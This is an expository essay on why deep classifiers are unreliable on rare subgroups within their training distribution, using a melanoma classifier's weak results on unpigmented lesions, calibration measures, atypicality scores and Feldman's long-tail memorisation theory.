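# Rare subgroups within the training distribution as a source of unreliable predictions in deep classifiers

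## How classifiers are trained and how their reliability is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph with the name of an object, or a news article with its topic. A deep classifier is a neural network, which applies a long chain of simple numerical operations to the input. These operations use many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from labelled examples.

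One deep classifier, All Data Are Ext (ADAE), sorts close-up photographs of skin lesions into melanoma and everything else. Its designers trained it on public images of 58,457 lesions, 5,106 of them labelled melanoma, and it came first in an international competition in 2020. Heinlein, Maron and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, tested it on lesions that doctors at German university hospitals had found suspicious and removed for a pathologist to diagnose. Among 1,571 test lesions, ADAE flagged 602 of the 653 melanomas, a sensitivity (the share of melanomas flagged) of 92%. The dermatologists who had examined the same patients caught 479, or 73%. ADAE raised more false alarms. It correctly cleared 67% of the lesions that were not melanoma, compared with 83% for the dermatologists.

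Melanomas without pigment account for 1 to 8% of melanoma cases, according to the case report *Amelanotic Nodular Melanoma Over the Knee Region*, and doctors find them hard to diagnose. On unpigmented lesions, ADAE's sensitivity was 37.5%. The published rates and lesion counts imply that the test set had only eight unpigmented melanomas, a very small sample, of which ADAE flagged three and the dermatologists seven. A second measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other lesion, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. ADAE's AUROC was 0.920 for pigmented lesions and 0.673 for unpigmented ones, with a confidence interval of 0.469 to 0.859 for the latter.

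Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues argue in *Beyond Confidence* (2023) that a classifier can predict badly on a kind of input that belongs to the training distribution but is rare in it. Because such inputs are few, the errors barely affect the average test score. The classifier's confidence may not reveal them either.

ADAE illustrates the claim but does not prove it, because the hospitals' photographs came from outside its training collections, and unpigmented tumours may be hard to recognise however many of them a network has seen. Other evidence on melanoma is mixed. *Melanoma recognition by a deep learning convolutional neural network* (2020) tested a commercial product on sets of 30 melanomas and 100 benign lesions each. Sensitivity was above 93% for three subtypes, including superficial spreading melanoma, but 53% (16 of 30) for melanomas under a nail. Scarcity in the training data does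 not guarantee failure, however. In *4320 Acral, Head and Neck Melanoma Subtype Classification Performance*, Shah, Arya and colleagues (2020) trained a network on about 10,000 images that included only ten acral melanomas (those found on palms, soles and nail beds). Its AUROC was 0.763 on acral lesions, only slightly below its 0.805 on other lesions.

### From a photograph to a probability

A neural network receives a photograph as a long list of numbers, one for each colour at each point. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) describes the network as having two parts. The first and much larger part, the feature extractor, turns the input into another, usually far shorter, list of numbers called the embedding. The second part, a linear classifier, calculates a score for each class by multiplying the numbers in the embedding by a set of weights, adding up the results and adding a constant.

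The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A last formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score of class k, and the sum runs over all classes. If "melanoma" scores 2.0 and "other" scores 0.5, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. The predicted class is normally the one with the highest probability, but users can set a different threshold when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Heinlein and colleagues, for example, used the data from an eighth hospital to choose a threshold at which ADAE would flag more than 85% of melanomas.

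Because the last step is so simple, two photographs with nearly the same embedding get nearly the same probabilities, whatever they show. If the feature extractor places a rare input, such as an unpigmented melanoma, among the harmless pink spots, the classifier will label it harmless, possibly with a high probability. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also use the embedding to measure how unusual an input is, based on its position relative to the training examples.

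### Training minimises an average

Training needs a number that tells how bad a prediction is. The usual choice for classifiers is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 for the correct class costs 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The training procedure changes the parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the average of this loss over the training examples:

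average loss = (1/n) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n)

Designers want to minimise the average loss over the whole training distribution, the probability distribution from which the examples come. Nobody knows that distribution, so they minimise the average loss over the examples instead. The standard name for this procedure is empirical risk minimisation (*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, 2026), and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as empirical risk minimisation over a set of neural networks.

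Every example has the same weight in that average, 1/n. It follows that a subgroup, a set of inputs that share some property, has a weight equal to its share of the examples. Group the terms and the average becomes

average loss = Σ over subgroups of (share of examples) × (average loss within the subgroup)

If a subgroup makes up 1% of the examples and has an average loss of 2, halving its loss would be a very large improvement for those inputs but would lower the overall average by only 0.01. Reducing the loss on each of the other examples by about 0.01 lowers the overall average by the same amount. When a change to the parameters helps the common inputs and hurts the rare ones, training will mostly favour the common ones because there are more of them.

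A subgroup can be rare even when every class has the same number of examples, a common set-up in research. For example, a training set with as many melanomas as harmless moles still has few unpigmented melanomas.

A network with enough parameters, however, may be able to fit every training example, including the rare ones. By the end of training, the loss is then close to zero on every subgroup, and fitting one subgroup no longer conflicts with fitting another. This low training loss does not show how well the network will do on new inputs of the rare kind.

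### The held-out test

For the same reason, developers test a classifier on labelled examples that they set aside before training. Its accuracy is the share of these examples it classifies correctly. ADAE classified 1,220 of the 1,571 hospital lesions correctly, or 77.7%. The dermatologists classified 1,239 correctly, or 78.9%, so their accuracy was slightly higher even though they missed far more melanomas. Accuracy counts a false alarm and a missed cancer as one error each, and more than half of the test lesions were not melanomas.

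Held-out tests have been central to the field for decades. The US military research agency DARPA adopted them in the late 1980s, after years of grand promises from AI researchers that nobody had a good way to check, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The paper also gives three conditions for using a test score to estimate the expected error, which is the average error over all the inputs that the distribution could produce. The test examples must have had no influence on the classifier, they must be independent draws from the distribution that the score is meant to describe, and there must be enough of them. At 95% accuracy, the random choice of test images shifts the measured accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points either way with 10,000 images, and by about 4 points with 100.

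Public test sets make the first of these conditions harder to meet. According to Hardt (2025) in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, critics of benchmarks complain that researchers who compete on the same test set for years end up with models fitted to its quirks.

If all three conditions hold, a good score roughly predicts how often the classifier will be right over the next ten thousand inputs, provided they come in the same mixture as before. This guarantee is useful, but it covers only the mixture as a whole. The classifier could be wrong on every input from a subgroup that makes up 1% of the mixture, and its overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

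The guarantee also does not extend to a different mixture. ADAE had an AUROC of 0.951 on the competition's test images and 0.898 on single photographs from the German hospitals (averaging over six photographs of each lesion raised it to 0.916). A doctor had already found each of the hospital lesions suspicious, and the cameras differed. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift. It can lower a classifier's scores even where no subgroup is rare, so the ADAE result alone cannot show how much of the trouble with unpigmented lesions came from rarity.

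### Confidence and calibration

A test score describes a classifier as a whole, but a doctor treating one patient would rather know how reliable a single prediction is. The obvious candidate for measuring this is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts. In the example with class scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the confidence is 0.82.

A classifier's confidence carries information about how reliable its predictions are. Heinlein and colleagues sorted ADAE's predictions into five levels of confidence. Among the 232 lesions at the highest level, ADAE flagged all 137 melanomas and cleared 96% of the rest. Among the 240 lesions at the lowest level, its AUROC was 0.531, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. However, these figures combine common and uncommon lesions.

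Putting predictions in a sensible order is one thing, and getting the probabilities right is another. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of its predictions that are correct. In the form that *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses, the condition is that for every value p,

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

so that of all the predictions made with a confidence of 0.7, 70% turn out right. Calibration is no substitute for accuracy. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to everything is perfectly calibrated and not much use.

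Since few predictions share exactly the same confidence, researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. For example, if a bin holds 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 90%, and 80 are correct, the gap is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. The classifier is overconfident in this bin because its confidence exceeds its accuracy. If 95 were correct, it would be underconfident. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence because it gives a false sense of security.

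The expected calibration error (ECE) combines the bins into one figure:

ECE = Σ over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

If a second bin contains 400 predictions at 60% confidence and 240 of them are correct, its gap is zero. The ECE across this bin and the one above is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.02. The result depends somewhat on the number of bins, and there is no best number.

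These definitions became standard for neural networks with *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which found the networks of its day poorly calibrated. That finding does not hold for all later networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) identified newer families of image classifiers that were both highly accurate and well calibrated. The way calibration is measured has changed less than the networks, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) still uses ECE.

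Each bin is an average, so it can hide overconfidence on rare inputs. Suppose a bin holds 100 predictions at 90% confidence, and 90 of them are correct. The gap is zero. But 95 of the inputs might be of common kinds, with 89 correct, and the other five of an unusual kind, with one correct. The classifier is far too confident on those five, yet the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Valdenegro-Toro suggests that people who need to avoid large errors look at the largest gap in any bin, but that would not help here because the bins group predictions by confidence, not by kind of input.

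A classifier may have low confidence because an input fits more than one class or because it is unlike the training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who call a prediction reliable if it has high confidence and is well calibrated, give examples from a set of unusual pictures. One picture correctly gets low confidence because it could fairly count as either a hog or a comic book. An origami hog also gets low confidence, but it is unlike anything in the training data. A toy hog is just as unfamiliar, yet it gets high confidence. A doctor would want to treat these three situations differently, and distinguishing them requires measuring both confidence and atypicality, which is how poorly the training data represent the input.

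## What makes an input rare but still in distribution

To say how poorly the training data represent an input, one first needs a picture of what the training distribution contains. Take an imaginary skin clinic where 80% of the photographed lesions are ordinary moles, 10% are harmless pink spots, 9.5% are pigmented melanomas and 0.5% are unpigmented melanomas. The clinic's distribution P is a mixture of these four subgroups:

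P = Σᵢ wᵢ Pᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the distribution of examples within subgroup i, and the weight wᵢ is the subgroup's share of the whole distribution. Drawing an example means picking a subgroup with probability wᵢ and then drawing from Pᵢ. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) uses the same model for driving data, where normal traffic is common and slowdowns after accidents are less common. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) applies it within a single class, such as pictures of birds, which can be divided into subgroups by species and by whether the bird is seen close up, in foliage or against the sky.

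### Rare, out of distribution, shifted or ambiguous

A rare subgroup is one with a small weight in the training distribution. The unpigmented melanomas are rare, but they come from the clinic's distribution just as moles do. There is no agreed threshold for rarity. Among the annotated datasets that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered for *Change is Hard*, the smallest group makes up 8.6% of the training examples in a set of cat and dog pictures, but only 0.2% (574 of 338,134) in a set of chest X-rays.

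The weight of a class is the sum of the weights of all subgroups with its label, so melanoma as a class has a weight of 10% here. Developers can spot a rare class by counting labels, but they can't find out this way that one melanoma in twenty has no pigment, because those cases have the same label as the rest.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. If someone uploads a chest X-ray to the skin classifier, rejecting the image is sensible, and out-of-distribution detectors exist to do that. An unpigmented melanoma, however, has a correct label that the classifier should find.

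The subgroups' weights can also change between training and use while each subgroup stays the same, which *ProME* (2026) describes as subpopulation shift. Suppose the classifier is right on 95% of moles, 90% of pink spots, 90% of pigmented melanomas and 40% of unpigmented ones. Its accuracy at the clinic is 93.75%. A specialist hospital that receives the doubtful cases might see the four kinds in shares of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which would lower the accuracy to 90.5%. The classifier is no worse on any kind of lesion, but the hospital sees a larger share of the kinds it already got wrong more often.

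Yang and colleagues distinguish four basic forms of subpopulation shift. In the first, some classes are scarcer in training than in use. In the second, some attributes, such as a type of background, are scarcer in training. In the third, an attribute is correlated with a label in training but not in use, which makes it a shortcut feature. In the fourth, an attribute that appears in use is missing from the training data entirely.

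Since nobody knows the future weights, a cautious designer can aim for the lowest loss under the worst possible weights. A weighted average never exceeds the largest value being averaged, so the worst case puts all the weight on the subgroup with the highest loss. The aim is then to minimize that subgroup's loss. Methods developed for subpopulation shift are therefore also relevant to rare subgroups even when the weights have not shifted.

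Rarity is separate from ambiguity and label error, which can also affect common inputs. For example, pathologists may disagree about a lesion that looks like thousands of others in the training data. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) measures how far an input is from its nearest neighbours in the data and, separately, how much those neighbours' labels differ. Its example is a judge who wants to disregard a prediction about a bail request and has to give a reason. The judge could say that the data contain hardly anyone like the defendant, or that similar defendants had different outcomes.

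A mislabelled picture can be recognised by comparing it with many similar pictures that are labelled correctly. Without them, it looks just like the only example from a rare subgroup. Feldman argues that one example is not enough for a learning algorithm to determine whether the subgroup it came from is common enough to be worth learning.

### Turning rarity into a score

Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the atypicality of an input x as

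a(x) = −max over classes y of log P(x | y)

P(x | y) is the probability density of x within class y, which is high where examples of that class lie close together. The formula takes the class that x fits best, and the minus sign turns a low density into a high score. Classes have a score of their own:

a(y) = −log P(y)

With natural logarithms, the clinic's melanoma class scores 2.3 and the harmless class 0.1. The first formula does not use class frequency, so a textbook melanoma has low input atypicality even where melanomas are rare.

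Unpigmented tumours make up 5% of the clinic's melanomas. If no other melanomas resemble them, an unpigmented tumour's density within the melanoma class is 0.05 times its density within the subgroup. Its negative log-density is therefore about 3.0 (−log 0.05) higher for the class than for the subgroup. Density within the subgroup also matters, so a member of a rare subgroup of nearly identical tumours can have a lower negative log-density for the class than a member of a common but widely varied subgroup.

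More seriously, taking the maximum over classes can make a rare member of one class seem typical because it resembles another class. An unpigmented melanoma, for example, may look much like a harmless pink spot. Its density is then low among melanomas but high among harmless lesions, and the formula uses the higher value, so the lesion counts as typical. If the classifier is also confident that the lesion is harmless, neither the density nor the confidence indicates the mistake.

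In practice nobody knows these densities, so users must estimate them from training examples. Yuksekgonul and colleagues do so in the network's embedding, where they fit a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each class. Each class gets its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embedding vary together. Sharing it saves a great deal of estimation: for an embedding of 2,048 numbers, one matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and separate matrices for 1,000 classes would have 2.1 billion. The score then becomes

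a(x) = ½ × minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μₖ) + constant

where z is the embedding of x, μₖ is the mean of class k and C is the shared covariance matrix. The expression after the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to deviations in directions where the data vary a lot. So the estimated atypicality is really a distance to the nearest class average.

Measuring an input's distance from its class average takes little compute but is crude. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that a class can have several clusters. The average may then lie in an empty region between them, and inputs in a common cluster can get a high score because they are far from that average.

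Distances to individual training examples avoid this problem. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried the average distance to the five nearest training examples and found broadly the same pattern of results. Li and colleagues convert such distances into a density for each class:

density ≈ η / (volume of a ball of radius r)

The distance r is how far from an input one must go to include a fixed share η of the class's training examples. With η at 1%, r is the distance to the tenth-nearest example in a class of 1,000 and to the nearest example in a class of 100. A class therefore does not look denser merely because it has more examples.

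A language model that classifies text needs no such fitting, since it already gives a probability to any text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measure how atypical a prompt is by the negative logarithm of its probability. They tested this on news articles with Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023. A plain report that Delta Air Lines was preparing to file for bankruptcy scored 171.5, among the most typical 1% of prompts. They give an odd sentence about a rich tennis fan nicknamed "Mattress Mack" as an atypical example. But each additional word adds to the score, so long prompts tend to score higher whatever they are about.

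### Confidence and atypicality together

Combining the two measures gives four quadrants, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues name and illustrate as follows.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typical input | Reliable: an ordinary golden retriever | Ambiguous: a picture that could be a hog or a comic book |
| Atypical input | Extrapolation: a toy hog | Untrustworthy: an origami hog |

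The quadrants have no fixed boundaries. An origami hog, for example, could be both unfamiliar and ambiguous. The quadrants suggest likely explanations but don't confirm them.

Some evidence suggests that ambiguity and atypicality scores catch different mistakes. Li and colleagues ranked test inputs by how likely the classifier was to be wrong, combining a score for ambiguity between the two leading classes with a score for atypicality within the predicted class. Ambiguity alone tends to miss confident errors far from the training data, while atypicality alone tends to miss errors near the boundary between classes. The combined ranking came first in 14 of 18 comparisons with 23 other methods, and second in the other four. But many of those comparisons used corrupted or deliberately manipulated inputs, so the result does not isolate the effect of rarity within the distribution.

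Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that groups inside the distribution can also be atypical, and that the goal is "to perform reliably for the entire spectrum". A detector that only sorts inputs into "in" and "out" is not enough for that, because it treats every "in" input as equally fit for prediction.

### Cases that strain the definitions

The hog pictures are an awkward choice because they come from ImageNet-R, which researchers usually treat as shifted data. ImageNet is a standard collection of about 1.3 million labelled images in 1,000 classes, and its makers told annotators to collect only photographs. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 of those classes. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary test images for these classes and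 63.9% of the renditions.

But the photographs-only rule did not keep out every rendition, and some classes, such as triceratops, already had many. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) used automatic classifiers to estimate that renditions make up between 0.4% and 1.2% of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 5,000 to 15,000 pictures. For LAION-200M, a collection of 200 million images from the web, the estimate is 7.9% to 13.9%. The same toy hog could thus be very unusual for a network trained on ImageNet and fairly ordinary for one trained on LAION-200M. ImageNet-R as a whole is still shifted data, because renditions are far more common in it than in ImageNet, but a single picture in it may or may not be out of distribution. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that at least 5% of its pictures are natural images.

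A subgroup can also belong to the distribution but be absent from the training sample. One with a weight of 1 in 100,000 will probably be missing from a training set of 10,000 images, and the classifier then has no more examples of it to learn from than if its weight were zero. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) created such gaps on purpose in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained networks to recognise 25 broad categories, such as dog or fungus, from 383 subtypes and tested them on 3,872 other subtypes of the same categories. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%.

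Su and colleagues say that their set-up fits neither of the usual kinds of distribution shift, because the broad label stays valid while the content of the image changes. In the mixture model, whether a missing subtype is in distribution depends on how the data were collected. If collectors sampled widely and missed it by chance, it is rare but in distribution, whereas if they left it out deliberately, its weight is zero and it is out of distribution. Neither the image nor the training set shows which happened, so a score computed from the image can only approximate whether the input is in distribution.

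An image can also be typical even when the patient belongs to a rare group. In the skin-image data that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used to adjust a classifier's confidence, the two darkest skin-tone categories had 555 of 4,145 images, or 13%. An image from this group still counts as typical if its embedding lies close to many training examples. An image from the largest group may be atypical because the tumour is uncommon or the photograph is badly lit. Atypicality is a property of the individual image, so an audit of atypical images and an audit by skin tone can't replace each other.

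A more basic problem with any score based on density is that it depends on how the inputs are represented. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that an invertible change of representation, which loses no information, can reorder inputs by density. Suppose a measurement x between 0 and 1 has density 2x. A value of 0.1 then has density 0.2 and looks unusual beside a value of 0.9, which has density 1.8. If we record z = x² for the same objects instead, the density of z is 1 everywhere, so both objects look equally typical.

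Atypicality is meaningful only relative to a chosen representation, whereas a subgroup's weight does not depend on that choice, since 0.5% of the lesions remain 0.5% in any units. Using the network's embedding to measure atypicality means assuming that distances there reflect relevant differences. That assumption is reasonable for predicting this network's errors, unless the network has failed to learn the feature that makes the input unusual.

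Weights also have a defect, because someone must first decide what counts as a subgroup. Any input is unique if described in enough detail. An image of an unpigmented melanoma, for example, may be the only one once the the patient's age, the lesion's location and the day of the photograph are specified. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that for any imperfect predictor one can define a group that contains only its errors. Only a perfect predictor could therefore be reliable in every conceivable group.

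Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose counting only groups that are large enough and whose members can be recognised from their data by a computation of bounded complexity. They illustrate the need for this limit with a forecast that gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days. It rains on eight. The mayor complains that the forecast overstated the chance of rain on the two sunny days, but nobody could have identified those days in advance.

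Their rule excludes groups defined after the fact, but the rarest remaining subgroups are the first to lose the guarantee when labelled examples are limited. The simplest bound they give on the number of labelled examples needed grows as 1/γ⁶, where γ is the smallest share of the population that a group may have. Halving γ multiplies this bound by 64, although they also prove a better one.

Feldman's model suggests another test, which is whether a correct prediction on one member of a subgroup tends to go with correct predictions on the others. Such subgroups need not match human categories. By this test, the Tuesday photographs are not a subgroup, but unpigmented melanomas may well be. This seems the better test for explaining errors, but groups such as skin tone also matter for reasons unrelated to how a network learns.

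### The argument and its weak points

With these definitions in place, the case for looking beyond average scores and confidence has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **Rare subgroups together carry real probability.** Feldman uses Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups, the 49,000 least common then make up 34% of all inputs, though none of them exceeds 0.01%. In a sample of 50,000 examples, about 17% are the only one of their subgroup. The objection is that the law is an assumption. Datasets with detailed annotations do show long tails, but the size of a tail depends on how finely one divides the data.

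2. **Classifiers are less accurate on rare subgroups.** Critics can reply that rarity need not be the cause. Unpigmented melanomas are hard for doctors too, and the network that Shah and colleagues trained on only ten acral melanomas did almost as well on acral lesions as on others.

3. **Average scores do not show it.** This premise is in some tension with the claim that rare subgroups carry real probability. If they make up a third of all inputs and the classifier does badly on most of them, the average will suffer visibly. What it cannot show is where the errors are, or that one particular subgroup of 0.5% fails almost completely.

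4. **Confidence does not show it.** *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) examined 504 image classifiers and found that they tend to be more overconfident where training data are sparse. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) makes the general point that one confidence value can mean different things for different types of input. But confidence is not blind to unfamiliar inputs. When the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell by 30 points on the unseen subtypes of Su and colleagues, its average confidence fell by 11. The premise is safe only in a weaker form: confidence gives too little warning.

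5. **Therefore, reliability must be assessed along the whole range of atypicality.** Strictly, the premises support only an assessment of rare subgroups. To get from there to atypicality, one must add that the score is high for the subgroups that fail, and an unpigmented melanoma that resembles a pink spot is a counterexample. Testing by atypicality can find weaknesses that nobody has named, but known subgroups still need tests of their own.

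## Why few training examples lead to errors

The simplest reason for a classifier to fail on a rare subgroup is that its training set contains no example of it. If a subgroup has frequency p and the training set consists of n independent draws from the training distribution, then

P(no example) = (1 − p)ⁿ

P(exactly one example) = n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

In a training set of n examples, a subgroup with a frequency of 1/n has one example on average. For large n, the chance that it has none is about 1/e, or 37%, and so is the chance that it has exactly one. It has two examples 18% of the time and three or more 8% of the time. At a frequency of 3/n, the chance of having none falls to 5%, and at 0.1/n it rises to 90%.

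In the imaginary skin clinic, unpigmented melanomas make up 0.5% of the lesions. A training set of 200 photographs contains one on average and could easily contain none. A set of 10,000 contains about 50 on average, so it is almost certain to include the subgroup, but it could miss smaller subgroups within it. If one lesion in 10,000 is an unpigmented melanoma under a nail, the larger set has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind.

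When there are many such subgroups, a training set is sure to miss some of them. Suppose 5,000 subgroups each have a frequency of 1 in 50,000, so that together they make up a tenth of the distribution. A training set of 50,000 examples will miss about 1,840 of them, and about 3.7% of future inputs will come from the missing subgroups.

Long before deep networks became common, researchers noticed that learning programs make many of their errors where training examples are few. In the 1980s, many programs learned a class as a list of alternative rules, called disjuncts. For example, a lesion might be suspicious if it is dark and irregular, or if it is pink and growing. Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, pointed out that many of the disjuncts covering only a few training examples had high error rates. They also found it hard to remove the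 bad small disjuncts without harming the rest of the class definition.

### Error as a function of group size

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use a formula for how the error on a group falls as its examples accumulate:

error = α n^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of training examples from the group, α sets the scale of the error, and β sets how fast it falls. δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because of noise in the outcomes or the limits of the model. Earlier work found curves of this shape for deep networks and several other kinds of classifier. Chen and colleagues found that the formula also fitted the errors of separate groups well in their experiments.

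In an invented case with α = 1.5, β = 0.35 and δ = 0.02, a group with 100,000 training examples has an error of about 5%. The error is 8% with 10,000 examples, 15% with 1,000, and 32% with 100. The classifier is the same for every group, and the groups would be equally hard with unlimited data because they share the same δ. Halving the part of the error above δ takes about seven times as many examples.

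The formula fails for the smallest groups. With three examples, it gives an impossible error of 104%. Chen and colleagues assume the formula only for groups above some minimum size, so it cannot describe a subgroup with one or two examples.

My invented case also assumes that a group learns only from its own examples. Real networks use the same parameters for all inputs, so a feature learned from common melanomas may help with rare ones. Suppose each of 100,000 examples from other groups is worth 1% of an example from the group itself. The group with 100 examples then has the equivalent of 1,100, and its error falls from 32% to 15%. Shared features may explain how the network of Shah and colleagues managed with only ten acral melanomas.

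Training examples from other groups can also increase errors on a rare group. If the training set contains thousands of harmless pink spots, each one pushes the network towards classifying an unpigmented melanoma as harmless. Chen and colleagues fit their curves to random subsamples of a dataset, which shrink all the groups at once, so the curves cannot separate the effect of a group's own size from the effect of the other groups' sizes.

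### Feldman's long-tail theory

Feldman notes that deep networks typically fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones, even when they classify only 50 to 80% of test examples correctly. This is puzzling on the classical view of learning, which holds that a model that fits every odd or mislabelled training example has overfit and will do worse on new inputs. Feldman argues that fitting odd examples improves accuracy on new inputs when the distribution has many rare subgroups.

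In the basic model there are N subgroups, and all members of a subgroup have the same label. A prior, which is a list of possible frequencies, describes how common subgroups tend to be. The learning algorithm cannot determine which subgroup has which frequency. It also cannot infer the labels of a substantial share of the subgroups from the other subgroups. This is the same assumption as in the invented learning curve, applied here to subgroups with very few examples.

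Next comes a definition of memorisation:

memorisation of example i = P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i)

The probabilities arise from the randomness in training, such as the parameters' random starting values. If 95% of training runs that include a picture label it correctly, compared with 20% of runs that exclude it, the picture's memorisation is the difference, 0.75. A picture of an ordinary golden retriever scores close to zero because the model can learn to label it correctly from the other retriever pictures.

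Average memorisation over the training set equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, apart from a tiny correction. A network that fits every training label and gets 76% of test examples right therefore has an average memorisation of about 0.24, so it must have fitted some of the training labels by memorising them.

Feldman then proves a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm. For examples that are the only ones of their subgroup in the training set, it is

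expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone examples that the model gets wrong)

with

τ₁ = E[p² (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[p (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

where E is an average over the possible frequencies p. The expression p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance that a subgroup has exactly one training example, so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subgroups for which this happened. The reasoning behind the bound is then short. A model that gets a lone example wrong also gets the rest of its subgroup wrong, and on average this costs τ₁ in accuracy. The full theorem has similar terms for subgroups with two examples, three examples and so on.

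A learner may be unable to tell which lone examples, the only ones from their subgroups in the training set, are worth memorising and which come from subgroups too rare to matter for accuracy. Feldman describes a distribution in which half of all inputs come from subgroups with a frequency of 1/n and the other half from subgroups with a frequency of 1/n². With n = 10,000, there are 5,000 uncommon subgroups and 50 million vanishingly rare ones. A training set of 10,000 then contains about 1,840 lone examples from uncommon subgroups and about 5,000 from vanishingly rare ones.

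Of the 6,840 training examples that each look unlike the rest, 5,000 are outliers and 1,840 come from rare subgroups. Learning an outlier's label barely improves accuracy, because another of its kind appears only once in 100 million inputs. The other 1,840 matter much more, because their subgroups supply 18.4% of future inputs. Nothing in the training set distinguishes the two kinds. If an algorithm ignores all 6,840 examples and guesses between two equally likely classes on inputs from the rare subgroups, its error rises by 9.2 percentage points. Fitting all the examples avoids this loss. An algorithm given the true frequencies could skip the outliers, but those frequencies are unknown in practice.

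Feldman's Zipf example has 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of which are the only example from their subgroup. In this case, τ₁ is about 0.47/n. With ten balanced classes, an algorithm that only guesses on these lone examples gets 90% of them wrong. This adds 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to a lowest achievable error of about 15%. With two classes, it adds 4 points to a lowest achievable error of 8.5%.

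Memorisation cannot remove that 15%, because it comes from subgroups missing from the training set. The chance that a new input belongs to a missing subgroup is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all subgroups. This nearly equals the expected share of lone examples, which is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, a fact used in the Good–Turing estimate. So about 17% of new inputs also come from missing subgroups, and guessing among ten classes gets 90% of them wrong. In this example, missing subgroups cause about twice as much error as a failure to memorise would add.

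Fitting lone examples noticeably improves accuracy only if some subgroups have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Otherwise, nearly all lone examples are outliers, and ignoring them barely reduces accuracy, however many there are. Even when some labels are wrong, fitting a lone example is still the best policy as long as its label is more likely to be right than any other label, though the benefit shrinks as the gap in probability narrows.

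Real photographs rarely repeat exactly, so the bound applies to them only if a classifier's predictions on one member of a subgroup are correlated with its predictions on the others. The bound shrinks as this correlation weakens. Feldman proves that the correlation holds for certain nearest-neighbour and linear classifiers under conditions on the data, but only argues that it is likely for deep networks. Experiments are needed to test whether deep networks use single examples in this way.

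### An experimental test

The theory predicts that some test images are classified correctly largely because of one particular training image. Finding them directly would mean leaving out each training image in turn and retraining the network many times, which takes millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, needed only thousands of runs because they trained each network on a random 70% of the training set. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

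Each ImageNet training image was therefore in the training sets of about 1,400 networks and missing from those of about 600. Comparing how often these two groups of networks classify the image correctly gives an estimate of its memorisation. The same comparison on a test image gives an estimate of the training image's influence on that test image. The same networks can be used to estimate memorisation for every training image and influence for every pair of training and test images.

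About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. When Feldman and Zhang removed these images, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when they removed the same number at random. The memorised images were therefore slightly more useful than average. This fits the theory, because many of them were outliers or mislabelled, while others were correctly labelled but unusual.

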